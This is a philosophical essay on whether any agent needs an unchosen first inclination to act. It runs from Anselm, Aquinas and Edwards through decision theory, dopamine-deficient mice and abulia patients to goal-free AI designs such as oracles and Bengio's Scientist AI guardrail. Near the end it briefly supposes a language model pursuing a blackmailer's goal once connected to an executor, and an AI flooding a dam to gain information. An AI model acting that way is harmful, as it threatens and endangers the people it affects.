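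Anselm's verdict that the second angel would not be just is hard to reconcile with his dialogue *On Truth*, which defines justice as uprightness of will kept for its own sake. By that definition, a robber who returns money under compulsion is not just, and neither is someone who feeds a hungry man to win admiration. The angel with only the will for justice has no such outside motive, so it seems to fit the definition. Gibson concludes that Anselm is not describing a real possibility, since the angel would be both just, because it has justice, and not just, because it wills from necessity.

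Elsewhere in *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm equates lacking justice with being unjust, which would seem to condemn the angel with only the will for happiness. Gibson points out that a lack of uprightness is a fault only where there is an obligation. For example, nobody is unjust for wearing a watch on the wrong wrist. Since this angel never received justice, it has not failed to keep it.

The teacher finally gives the angel both inclinations. The will for justice restrains the will for happiness, but the angel can still want more happiness than it should. It can therefore do wrong, and it deserves credit if it does right. *St Anselm on Sin and Free Will Part 3* (2013) argues that this cooperation between the two wills makes sin possible. God gave the devil both inclinations, and the devil chose happiness over justice. The dialogue's explanation, quoted in *Gradations of Volition in St.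 Anselm's Philosophical Psychology*, is "Only because he wills". Anselm adds that this will was, so to speak, its own efficient cause.

### The regress, premise by premise

Anselm's argument about the unfinished angel has two premises and two conclusions:

1. To move itself to will something, an agent must already will something.
2. An agent with no inclination wills nothing.
3. So an agent with no inclination cannot move itself to will.
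4. So if it ever comes to will something, its first inclination comes from outside its own choice.

"Outside its own choice" includes accidents as well as the acts of a creator. If a random fault in a memory chip gave the blank sand counter its first goal, the conclusion would still be true.

The first premise is plausible for deliberate changes in what someone wants. A man who sets out to acquire a taste for opera has some earlier wish, perhaps to please his wife. If he had no such wish and simply woke up one day loving opera, we would not say that he had given himself the taste. If every self-caused wish needs an earlier one, and the agent has had only finitely many wishes, then it did not cause its first. An endless series of earlier wishes would avoid this conclusion, but an agent with a finite history could have had one only if its wishes came faster and faster the further back one looked,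 and even then it would not have chosen to have the series.

The second premise is more open to doubt. People who believe in spontaneous action think an agent could make a choice that expresses no standing inclination. Anselm's account of the devil comes close to this. If a will can be its own efficient cause when it chooses between happiness and justice, then perhaps the blank angel's first act of will could also be its own cause.

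Anselm could answer that the devil already wanted both happiness and justice, so either choice would have had some appeal for him, whereas nothing appeals to the blank angel. This difference is real, but it settles the matter only if an agent can choose only what appeals to it, which a believer in spontaneous action denies. The regress is therefore a more convincing argument that no agent can deliberately choose its first inclination than that no agent could act without one.

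### Aquinas on what first moves the will

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave a version of the regress in the *Summa Theologica* that starts from everyday planning. He distinguished why the will acts at all from why it chooses one thing instead of another. The same distinction applies to sight, since eyes sometimes see and sometimes don't, and when they see, they sometimes see white and sometimes black. Aquinas thought the intellect helps determine what the will chooses by presenting something to it as good.

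Aquinas holds that a person's will can move itself, but only by means of something the person already wants. A sick man who wants to be healed thinks about how to get well, realises that a doctor could heal him, and so comes to want a doctor. But the man has not always wanted to be healed. If he had brought himself to want this in the same way, he would have needed an earlier wish and more deliberation, and the same would be true of that wish. Aquinas says this cannot go on to infinity, so something outside the will must have started the series.

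The sand counter comes to want boats in the same way, but such reasoning can't supply the final goal it starts from.

Aquinas considers the objection that a voluntary act must come from within. He replies that the act's immediate source must be within the agent, but that source can have an outside cause. Such a cause does not coerce the will, because coercion goes against the will, and a will cannot both will and not will the same thing.

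Aquinas's discussion of the stars suggests why he would doubt that an outside cause could push a will with no inclinations into action without giving it a lasting one. He allows that cold weather can make someone want to light a fire, but he says it does so by presenting an object to the will, not by prompting it from within. The prospect of warmth would attract only someone already disposed to find it good.

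Aquinas concludes that the first mover is God. The regress alone does not establish this, so he adds that only God creates the rational soul, and that only God, as the universal good, could give the will its inclination towards good in general. Someone who rejects these premises could accept the regress and attribute the first movement to evolution or a team of engineers. Even on Aquinas's view, the first movement leaves many choices open, because God moves the will towards good in general and people then use reason to choose particular things that are good or merely seem so.

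### Edwards against freedom as indifference

Jonathan Edwards, a Calvinist minister in colonial New England, wrote *Freedom of the Will* (1754) against the Arminians of his day, Protestants who held that people can freely accept or refuse God's grace. Many of them believed that a will is free only if no prior inclination settles its choice, a view philosophers call the liberty of indifference. Edwards argues that this view contradicts itself.

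He first argues that the indifference would have to be complete. If one side of a pair of scales were already heavier by one unit and could add another unit to itself by its own power, only the second unit would be its own doing. Likewise, if freedom means that the will alone determines its choice, any earlier leaning takes away from that freedom.

Edwards then asks when the free choice happens. If the soul chooses while still indifferent, it prefers one option and has no preference at the same moment. If the choice comes immediately after the indifference, no earlier choice produced it. Edwards infers that the will did not determine the choice, which is the opposite of what his opponents wanted.

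Edwards last argues against the suggestion, familiar from John Locke, that freedom lies in the power to put off choosing until one has thought the matter over. He replies that putting off a choice is itself a choice. A woman who decides to wait before answering a job offer has already made a decision. If the freedom of that decision consists in her power to suspend it too, she must be able to put off deciding whether to put off deciding, and so on without end. Edwards adds that this account places the freedom of accepting the job in the earlier decision to wait, which is a different act.

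These arguments succeed against anyone who thinks that an act is free only if an earlier free choice determined it. They are weaker against the idea that a preference can begin with a choice. If choosing tea simply is preferring it, Edwards is right that no one can choose tea while having no preference between tea and coffee. But the preference might begin at the moment of choice. The agent would then not have chosen to have the preference, but it would not have needed a prior inclination either.

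### What defenders of indifference reply

Some of Edwards's opponents said that the indifference they meant belonged to the will's power, not its inclinations. Edwards doubted that they meant anything clear, but the distinction makes sense. A man who loves coffee is not indifferent between coffee and tea, yet he may still have the power to order tea. Edwards thought he could not order tea while his preference for coffee prevailed. That claim is about whether the man has the power, so it presupposes that we understand what having it would mean.

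Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, had defined freedom in terms of such a power in 1588. He called an agent free if it can either act or not act when everything required for acting is in place. Those requirements may include desires. Duns Scotus likewise gave the free will two inclinations, one to advantage and one to justice. Neither view requires an agent with no inclination, so a person could accept this kind of freedom and still believe claim B.

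Albert Taylor Bledsoe, an American mathematician and lawyer, wrote a book-length reply to Edwards, *An Examination of President Edwards' Inquiry into the Freedom of the Will* (1845). He argued that an act of will is something the mind does, without needing an earlier act to do it, and not an effect that something else produces in the mind. If he is right, Edwards's regress never starts, because it assumes that a self-determined choice requires an earlier choice.

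Bledsoe also accused Edwards of treating desire and will as the same thing. He held that desires belong to the sensibility, the part of the mind that feels, and that feeling is passive and only the will acts. A hungry man may strongly desire the bread in a shop window while his will to take it or leave it remains undetermined.

Bledsoe's first argument is a good answer to the demand for an earlier choice, but it gives no further explanation of why the mind made this choice and not another. Edwards would have called that chance. Bledsoe's free agent also differs from Anselm's blank angel. The hungry man has an inclination in the broad sense, because the bread matters more to him than the pavement does. Bledsoe disputes whether such inclinations produce our choices, but he does not show that someone who had never felt any desire could choose.

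### The Tortoise and the rock

A modern version of the regress does without the will altogether. Yudkowsky's *Created Already In Motion* (2008) begins with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a simple piece of geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

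The Tortoise accepts the premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles gets it to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, and adding more premises in the same way would never change that.

Yudkowsky concludes that instead of another premise, the Tortoise needs a process that adds Z to its beliefs when it believes A, B and C. He calls such a process a "dynamic", meaning something that happens in a mind rather than a statement the mind stores. A rock has no such process, so no argument could persuade it.

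Yudkowsky then applies the point to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off would be fuzzle. It will do nothing unless it also has a process that turns plans it considers fuzzle into movements. Telling it that acting on such plans would be fuzzle only gives it one more belief. Even if it accepted a proof that minds with the missing process are more fuzzle than minds without it, nothing would change unless it already tended to rewrite itself in ways it believed to be more fuzzle. In his phrase, a mind must be "created already in motion".

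One reader objected that the process would need a second process to set it going, then a third, and so on. The reply was that dynamics operate without instructions, just as a stone falls without being told to obey the law of gravity. The regress arises only when someone tries to replace a working mechanism with a description of it.

Unlike Anselm's version, this one does not assume that whatever moves itself must first will to move, so it applies to a computer as well as to an angel. But it establishes less, because the mechanism that gets a mind started might not be an inclination.

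### Whether a rule is an inclination

A rule of inference usually isn't an inclination. Suppose a program believes that a village will flood if a dam breaks, and then learns that the dam has broken. It concludes that the village will flood. It would have concluded just as readily that the village was safe if its premises had supported that. The program has a disposition to draw conclusions, but it doesn't prefer any outcome to another.

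Infinitely many conclusions follow from any belief, including useless ones such as "the dam has broken or the moon is made of cheese", so the program needs some way of deciding which to draw next. It might always draw the shortest first. If drawing a conclusion counts as an action, this fixed order favours some actions over others and so technically meets the definition of an inclination. But it would be a stretch to say that the program wants short sentences, because it would do nothing to get more of them if someone blocked its usual way of working.

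William James used a similar test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to distinguish minds from magnets. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against the card. If there is a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way over or around it. A machine built to turn left at every wall is like the filings. It is an agent in Legg and Hutter's loose sense, but it has no goal that it would find another way to reach if it were blocked.

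A rule of action, such as Yudkowsky's process for carrying out fuzzle plans, is closer to an inclination but still incomplete. The mind does nothing if it has the process but considers no plan fuzzle, or if it considers many plans fuzzle but lacks the process. It needs both for some plans to count for more in what it does. Another reader noted that "fuzzle", as Yudkowsky describes it, means little more than "chosen", since any agent, even a thief, has a process that sends whatever it decides to do to its action system, whether moral or not.

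Claim B can therefore mean two things. In the weaker version, an agent needs some standing disposition to turn its inputs into behaviour. This is hard to deny for any machine, since even one that picks between equal options by tossing a coin must have a mechanism for tossing it. In the stronger version, some outcomes or actions must matter more to the agent than others. Yudkowsky's argument establishes the weaker version. The stronger one is plausible for agents that pursue ends, like Romeo, but it also requires the premise that action always has an end.

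If the engineers gave the blank sand counter rules of inference, it might deduce the tides for the next thousand years but never begin to act.

### Whether a reason could supply the first motive

Philosophers who reject the Humean theory of motivation may think there is another way for the blank angel to begin to act. Suppose it sees a child drowning and understands that this is a reason to help. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires arise because a person recognises a reason, so those desires can't explain why the reason moves that person. If he was right, the angel could come to want to save the child without having wanted anything before.

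But another angel could presumably understand all the facts about the child and stay where it was, as the Tortoise accepts the premises without drawing the conclusion. The natural candidate for the difference between the two angels is a disposition to be moved by what one judges to be a reason. T. M. Scanlon regards roughly this kind of disposition as part of being rational. An angel that has it is already in motion in Yudkowsky's sense, even before it has its first reason.

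This disposition seems to satisfy the definition of an inclination, because it makes actions with good reasons behind them count for more. But it is far more open than a desire to count sand, since it does not lead the agent to care about children or beaches until the agent judges that there is a reason to. The stronger version of claim B holds if we count such an open disposition as an inclination, but fails if we require a prior desire for something in particular.

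The answer also affects how well an agent's starting disposition predicts its later goals. If Hume was right, the angel's later goals must develop from whatever it wanted first. If Nagel was right, two angels that began with only a sensitivity to reasons might arrive at the same goals because the same reasons moved them both. The regress is compatible with either view.

### Minds that only watch the weather

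The blank angel is a useful example only if a mind can exist without any disposition to act. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes creatures that suggest it can. The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings rooted to the ground on another planet. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and take a deep interest in the local weather, but they can't do anything about it and aren't even disposed to try. Strawson uses them to argue against theories that having a mind necessarily involves being disposed to behave in certain ways.

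Strawson's Weather Watchers have desires. One of them may hope for sunshine and be disappointed when it hails. This makes no sense if desires are dispositions to act. A supporter of that theory could reply that the creature would move to a sunnier spot if it had legs, but Strawson stipulates that it has no such disposition. He thinks desire is more closely tied to feelings such as pleasure and disappointment. The example is persuasive to the extent that we find it natural to say the creature wants the sun to come out.

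If the Weather Watchers are possible, a mind can understand its surroundings and never act on them. This supports Anselm's idea that an angel could have all its powers and still not move itself. Claim B is about agents, and the Weather Watchers do not act, so they are not a counterexample to it. They also show that an inclination may not be enough for action. They prefer sunshine to hail, but they have nothing like the process Yudkowsky describes for turning a favoured plan into a movement.

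Suppose we take away these creatures' hopes and disappointments and give them legs. They would then be much closer to Anselm's blank angel. They might know that it was sunny on the other side of the hill, but this would give them no more reason to walk there than to stay put. They could still twitch or fall over, but if one set off for the sunshine, we would naturally suppose that it had begun to care about the sun, or that something in it had been disposed to respond to such facts all along.

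The original Weather Watchers might already be acting, since a creature that decides to think about one cloud instead of another seems to be doing something, even if nobody can see it. Strawson argued in a later paper, *Mental Ballistics* (2003), that most of our thoughts simply come to us, and that our part is mainly to set our minds to a topic and wait. A Weather Watcher whose thoughts simply came to it would not be acting, but one that set its mind to a particular cloud would be, and the regress would then apply to its choice of cloud.

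### How far the regress reaches

At most, then, the regress proves that an agent needs some starting disposition that it did not choose, not that all agents need the same one. Similarly, everyone who speaks must have had a first language, but it need not be the same language for everyone. Aquinas does hold that every will begins with an inclination towards good in general, but he derives this from his account of what a will is, not from the regress.

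The regress also does not show that the first disposition must be morally good or bad. Anselm's angel is evidence against this. Once God gives it the will for happiness, it is inclined strongly enough to want to be like God, yet Anselm still counts it as neither just nor unjust. He may have been wrong about this angel, but he did not think that having an inclination was enough to make an agent good or bad.

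A commenter on *Created Already In Motion* similarly said of knowledge that having to start somewhere does not mean starting in the right place. Engineers who want the blank sand counter to act must give it some initial interest, but an interest in sand, in the villagers' safety or in their deaths would get it to act equally well.

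## What happens when every option counts the same

An agent with a clear goal can sometimes be as indifferent as the blank sand counter. Suppose the ordinary sand counter reaches a fork in a path, with a beach on each side. The beaches are equally far away and hold the same amount of uncounted sand, so both directions serve the count equally well, and the ordinary counter has no more reason to prefer one than the blank counter does. If someone tips an extra bucket of sand onto the left-hand beach, the ordinary counter will go left, but the blank counter will still have no preference, whatever we put on the beach.

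The bucket is only a rough test. A student torn between law and music might stay torn after learning that the law job pays £100 a year more, because the two careers are too different for her to compare that precisely. But she does care about money, so a large enough sum would settle the matter for her, whereas no sum would settle it for the blank machine.

### Picking between equal options

The traditional example of a tie is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to go to one bale rather than the other, so it stays where it is and starves. The puzzle is older than Buridan, since Aristotle mentions a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, stands equally far from food and drink, and doesn't move.

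Buridan's ass has no reason to prefer one bale of hay to the other, but it has a good reason to go to one of them. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser built a theory on this difference in their paper "Picking and Choosing" (1977). As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they say that people choose when a difference in their preferences settles what they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical. A shopper faced with fifty identical tins of soup picks one. On their account, someone who picks also prefers any of the options to none. If the shopper didn't want soup, she would have no reason to pick a tin.

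Something must still determine which tin the shopper takes. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that when reasons don't single out an option, the agent has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Her hand may go to the nearest tin. The sand counter could toss a coin at the fork, or always go left when two paths tie.

### Edwards and the chessboard

Isaac Watts, the English hymn writer, thought that choices between equally good options proved the will's independence. He wrote that he could turn his face to the north or the south without any motive for preferring one. In such cases, he thought, the will determines itself, and the thing it chooses becomes agreeable because it was chosen. Watts compared this to a man who takes a plot of land in an uninhabited country and then enjoys it as his own.

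Edwards replies to Watts in *Concerning the Will determining in things which are perfectly indifferent*, a section of *Freedom of the Will* that CCEL hosts online. He first argues that a will can't choose while it is perfectly indifferent. He adds that the will's preference can't result from its choice, because choosing something is preferring it, so the preference would result from itself. Watts could still answer that the preference simply begins with the choice.

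Edwards's description of such cases is more persuasive. Suppose a friend asks him to touch one square of a chessboard, and he has no reason to prefer any of the sixty-four. He first decides to touch a square because his friend asked. He then decides to choose it by accident, perhaps by touching whichever square he is looking at, because that is a convenient way to do what he agreed to do. Finally, he touches that square to carry out his plan. He has a motive at every step, even though he never thinks this square is better than the others.

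Edwards thinks that Watts confused indifference about objects with indifference about actions. A guest may prefer the larger of two slices of cake but take the smaller one to be polite. A person may likewise value two eggs equally and still have some reason, unrelated to their merits, to reach for one of them. Indifference can also disappear as the moment of action approaches. When the friend makes the request, Edwards doesn't mind which square he touches, but he does once his eye has settled on one and he has resolved to follow his eye.

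Edwards adds that such an accident will always be available, because attention never rests evenly on several things for long. This is plausible, but it doesn't refute Watts, because someone who believes in spontaneous action could say that people sometimes skip the middle step and just touch a square. Introspection probably can't settle this, since Edwards allows that all three steps may take only a moment. Still, his account weakens Watts's evidence, because touching a square would feel just as easy if a stray glance had selected it.

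The blank sand counter would not use a stray glance to choose a square, even if its camera happened to be pointing at one. It has no wish to please a friend or try an experiment, so it has no reason to touch any square. An accident can break a tie only for an agent that wants the tie broken. Edwards therefore held that a mind that stays in perfect equilibrium performs no act of will.

### Lamport's limit on deciding in time

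A tie can delay even an agent that strongly wants to break it. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, proved that a system choosing between separate options based on a continuously varying input cannot guarantee a decision by any fixed deadline.

In the proof, Lamport puts one bale of hay at position 0 and the other at position 1. The ass starts at position x, and Aₜ(x) is its position after time t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that a slight change in the starting position makes only a slight change in the position at time t. As x goes from 0 to 1, Aₜ(x) must then take every value between 0 and 1. So for any deadline, even the moment the ass would starve, there is a range of starting positions from which it has not reached either bale.

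A rule such as "if you can't decide, go left" doesn't help, because the ass must then decide whether it is unable to decide, and this decision has the same problem. Random jolts don't help either. They make it nearly impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball starts in a random place, a jolt is as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off. The proof depends only on continuity, which Lamport considers a standard requirement of physical theories, so it applies however the ass makes up its mind. He believes that quantum mechanics doesn't avoid the problem, but says he has no general argument for this.

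One of his examples is a driver who must either wait for a train or cross in front of it. A driver who arrives early enough gets across, and one who arrives late enough waits. By the same reasoning, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road is safer, because he can stop in front of it and take as long as he likes to choose a side.

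In practice, long delays can be very rare. Suppose the ass's distance from the midpoint grows in proportion to itself, as for a ball starting to roll off a ridge. If the ass starts at a random point between the bales, the probability that it is still undecided after t seconds is

P(undecided) = e^(−kt)

where k measures how quickly the distance grows. With k = 1, the probability is about 1 in 22,000 after ten seconds and 1 in 485 million after twenty. Lamport reports the same exponential decline for well-designed computer circuits. A circuit that represents 0 as zero volts and 1 as five volts can get stuck at 2.5, and some parts of the computer may then read a 0 where others read a 1. Engineers deal with this by giving the circuit a little more time.

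Psychologists seem to have overlooked the effect. In a note on *Buridan's Principle* (1984), Lamport recalls a study of how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The study's formula, which fitted the data perfectly, implied that the time grows without limit as the alternatives become equal. But the author drew a curve with a finite peak and never mentioned the discrepancy.

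An ass that starves because it cannot choose between two equal piles of hay still wants to eat. Inaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no inclinations, though a tie is unlikely to explain inaction that lasts for days.

### When no outcome matters

To model the blank sand counter, we can return to the planner that faced the storm and give it a utility function with the same value, c, for every outcome. The probabilities of the possible outcomes of an action add up to 1, so for any action a:

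EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × c = c

If every outcome has the same utility, every action is optimal, including wrecking the machine, and an instruction to maximize expected utility gives no reason to choose one over another. More intelligence would not help. A better forecaster would assign different probabilities to the outcomes, but they would still add up to 1, so every action would still have the same expected utility.

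A real program would still act if every option had the same score. Many programming libraries return the first option in the list when several tie for the highest score, so the program's action would depend on the order in which its programmers happened to type the options.

Another common design makes better actions more probable instead of always taking the best one. It is called a softmax policy, and the probability of taking action a is

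π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the value the agent expects from the action, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. If all the Q values are equal, they cancel out and every action is equally probable, so with three actions each has probability 1/3.

When a machine is equally likely to choose each option, its choices depend on how the programmers divided up the options, so the rule is less neutral than it looks. If the machine can stay put, go north or go south, it will stay put a third of the time. If the programmers add east and west to the list, it will stay put a fifth of the time, although its attitude to staying put hasn't changed.

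A third design starts from a default policy π₀, a set of probabilities that the agent follows unless it expects to gain by departing from them:

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ π₀(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)

This policy is the best one for an agent that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for straying from the default. The penalty is τ times a standard measure of how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the default ones. If all actions have the same value, straying gains nothing, so the agent follows the default exactly. For example, if π₀ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), every Q is 5 and τ is 1, multiplying each probability by e⁵, or about 148.4, gives 103.9, 29.7 and 14.8. Dividing these by their total, 148.4, gives the original probabilities.

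| Policy | Stay put | Go north | Go south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, equal values | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Default, equal values | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Default, going south worth 1 more | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

#### Whether a default is a preference

The machine that follows its default stays put seven times as often as it goes south, which looks like a preference. A softmax machine with no default would choose the three actions with the same frequencies at τ = 1 if it valued them at ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1 (about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30), so nobody could tell the two machines apart by counting their actions.

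We could tell the two machines apart by changing the temperature. At τ = 2, the machine with real preferences chooses more randomly, with probabilities of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As τ approaches zero, it almost always stays put. The machine with only a default keeps to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every temperature. James's test with the magnet and Romeo would also separate a habit from a goal. If a fence blocked the way north, a machine with only a default would not look for a gate.

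A default is therefore a statistical bias, and it satisfies the weaker version of claim B, which requires only a standing disposition to turn inputs into behaviour. It does not satisfy the stronger version, because the machine goes north more often than south even though going north doesn't matter more to it.

Whether a movement counts as action depends on what it is for. When the ordinary sand counter tosses a coin at the fork, the toss is part of getting to a beach, which it does for a reason. The blank machine could use the same coin and take the same path, but the toss would serve no purpose. On the standard conception of agency, the blank machine's movement is mere behaviour, like a hiccup. Someone who believes in spontaneous action could call it an action, but would then have to explain how it differs from a hiccup.

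A blank machine, which values every option equally, can still do damage by acting without a goal. If it took 10,000 half-metre steps, each north or south at random, it would typically end up about 50 metres from where it started, possibly inside someone's home. Although it would not resist being switched off, it could injure a sleeping child in its path because it would not try to avoid them.

### Mice without dopamine

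No experiment has removed all of an animal's inclinations. The closest approach may be a strain of mice that Zhou and Palmiter created and described in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995). These mice cannot make dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. A few weeks after birth they became inactive and stopped eating. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, they moved and ate more than normal mice did. Their circuits for eating had evidently developed but were inactive without dopamine.

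Untreated mice of this kind starve at about three weeks old. In *Dysregulation of dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum inhibits feeding*, Sotak, Hnasko and colleagues (2005) kept some alive with daily injections of L-dopa and tested them when their dopamine had fallen to about 1% of normal. In others, they used a virus to restore dopamine in the nerve cells that supply the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain. Those mice could then eat enough to live without injections.

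The mice might be too sluggish to eat. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) separated movement from motivation by giving some of them caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without restoring dopamine. Ten mice first learned, with the help of L-dopa, that pressing either of two levers produced food. For the next twelve days, only one lever worked, and lights blinked above it. Five mice received L-dopa before each session, and the other five received caffeine.

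The L-dopa group came to prefer the working lever, but the caffeine group never did. The mice on caffeine could walk, press and chew. Both groups ate every pellet, but the L-dopa group fetched theirs in under five seconds on average, while the caffeine group roamed around the chamber first and took longer as the days went by.

The caffeine group seems not to have learned which lever worked, since these mice learned it only gradually when they later received L-dopa. Robinson and colleagues also describe an earlier maze experiment that separates knowledge from motivation better. Mice without dopamine entered the arms of the maze at random, although they ate the food when they found it. On their first day with L-dopa, they favoured the arm with the food, so they had already learned where it was.

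These mice still preferred sugar water to plain water, though, when *Reward without dopamine* (Cannon and Palmiter, 2003) measured how often they licked from different bottles. They only initiated licking less often than normal mice. This makes them more like Strawson's Weather Watchers, who prefer sunshine but do nothing to reach it, than like Anselm's blank angel. They may lack the step from preferring something to pursuing it.

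Dopamine-deficient mice may pursue more than even this suggests. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, filmed the mice at night, one or three days after their last dose of L-dopa. The mice did not differ significantly from normal mice in how often or how long they fed, even after three days, when their dopamine was too low to detect. Yet they took in much less food. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the motivation to eat survives, and suggest that the mice may have trouble swallowing.

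This evidence seriously challenges the popular picture of a healthy mouse that starves because it doesn't want food, but it has limits. Each group in the study's activity test had only six mice, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also counted any contact between the mouth and the food as eating, and they provided a soft gel because these mice struggle with hard pellets. Together, the experiments suggest that losing dopamine damages movement, some kinds of learning, perhaps swallowing, and the pursuit of food, but it is hard to tell how much it damages each.

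### Patients who do not begin

Some people with brain injuries also rarely begin anything. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* sorts their conditions into apathy, abulia and akinetic mutism. Patients with akinetic mutism, the most disabling of the three, are awake and have working senses and muscles, but they cannot voluntarily start to move or speak.

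*Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* adds that such patients typically have normal muscle tone and reflexes. They may swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone. We might expect this of someone whose practised responses remain when nothing else prompts an action, much as the default policy remains when all values are equal.

*Case Report*, a paper about catatonic stupor, describes a man who lay motionless with his eyes shut after a brain haemorrhage. His doctors thought he was in a coma until, several days later, a junior doctor casually asked him to open his mouth and discovered that he was awake and fully aware of his surroundings. He answered with gestures when prompted, but he never initiated contact, even to ask for help.

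The haemorrhage had also destroyed the nerve centres he needed to open his eyes, and such complications are common. *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* includes slow thinking and poor attention among the signs of abulia, whose name comes from the Greek for "lack of will". *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 48-year-old woman whose eyes moved normally but who could not respond to commands. She had had strokes on both sides of the brain and had a severe thyroid disorder. An observer at the bedside can't easily tell whether a patient like her wants nothing, wants something but can't begin, or doesn't follow what people say.

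In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a woman who had been motionless and mute after a stroke. When she could speak again, she said that she had felt no anguish at being unable to communicate and had simply had nothing to say. Her account suggests that the motives themselves had gone, though it is one person's recollection.

The human and animal cases both involve the dorsal striatum. *Abulia following penetrating brain injury during endoscopic sinus surgery* notes that, among patients with damage to the basal ganglia, abulia occurs most often when the damage is to the caudate, which is part of the dorsal striatum. But the conditions respond differently to drugs. According to *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, such as apomorphine, appear to help patients with akinetic mutism, while L-dopa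 does not. In the mice that Sotak and colleagues studied, L-dopa restored feeding, and apomorphine produced less than 21% as much feeding. "Loss of motivation" therefore probably refers to several different failures.

We would expect these cases if claim B were true, since the patients and mice act less as their motivation fails. The cases can't prove the claim, because no patient or mouse has lost all inclinations without losing anything else.

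### Machines meant to have no goals

Biology doesn't supply a capable system that prefers no outcome to any other, but engineers can try to build one. The simplest proposal is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Armstrong's argument uses an oracle as a component of an agent, but many people hope that one would be safe by itself. Its score depends only on the accuracy of its answers, so it should not prefer good news to bad.

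Large language models begin their training as predictors of a similar kind. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. Suppose a sentence about the sea continues with "calm" 70% of the time, "rough" 20% and "frozen" 10%. The model's average penalty is lowest, at about 0.80, if it assigns exactly those probabilities. If it assigned a third to each word, the average would be about 1.10. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the next word, not on whether the sea is calm.

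Developers usually then train the model with rewards for good answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. With that penalty, the best policy is given by the default formula above, with the predictor as π₀ and the reward as Q. If every answer earned the same reward, the best policy would be the original predictor. On this picture, developers add any preference through unequal rewards.

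However, the predictor's default already reflects the goals of the people who wrote its training text. If the model continues a blackmailer's letter, the continuation will probably contain threats. This can happen even if the model doesn't want money, just as an actor can play a blackmailer without wanting money. But if someone connects the model to a program that carries out whatever plan it writes, the combined system will pursue the blackmailer's goal.

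#### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more deliberate design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit organization, LawZero, in the same year to develop it. A language model imitates what people write, including their lies and their ambitions. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote it. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities:

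P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories about the sea wall fit the evidence. One has a probability of 0.75 and implies that the wall will hold with probability 0.9. The other has a probability of 0.25 and implies that it will hold with probability 0.1. The system's estimate of the probability that the wall will hold would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it used only the more likely theory, its estimate would be 0.9.

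Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. They want to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and restrict the means. They argue that the data and the system's starting assumptions determine a single correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to favour the answers that suited it, though an imperfectly trained one might have some.

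They also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and allow the action only if that probability was below a set limit. Even if the estimate is neutral, the guardrail enforces the priorities of whoever sets the limit and decides what counts as harm. If evacuating the village carries a 2% risk of injuring someone, a limit of 1% forbids the evacuation and a limit of 5% allows it.

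#### Whether inclinations return

Critics can object that a useful predictor has to make choices of its own, and that its inclinations will come back through them.

A machine that values every option equally may still have to choose which questions to investigate. A system that only answers people's questions doesn't face this problem, but a scientist also decides which experiments to run. If the machine ranks experiments by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, it favors gaining information. The most informative test of whether a dam can survive a flood may be to flood it. People could keep the final choice for themselves or forbid experiments that the system expects to cause harm, but both remedies bring in someone's preferences about outcomes.

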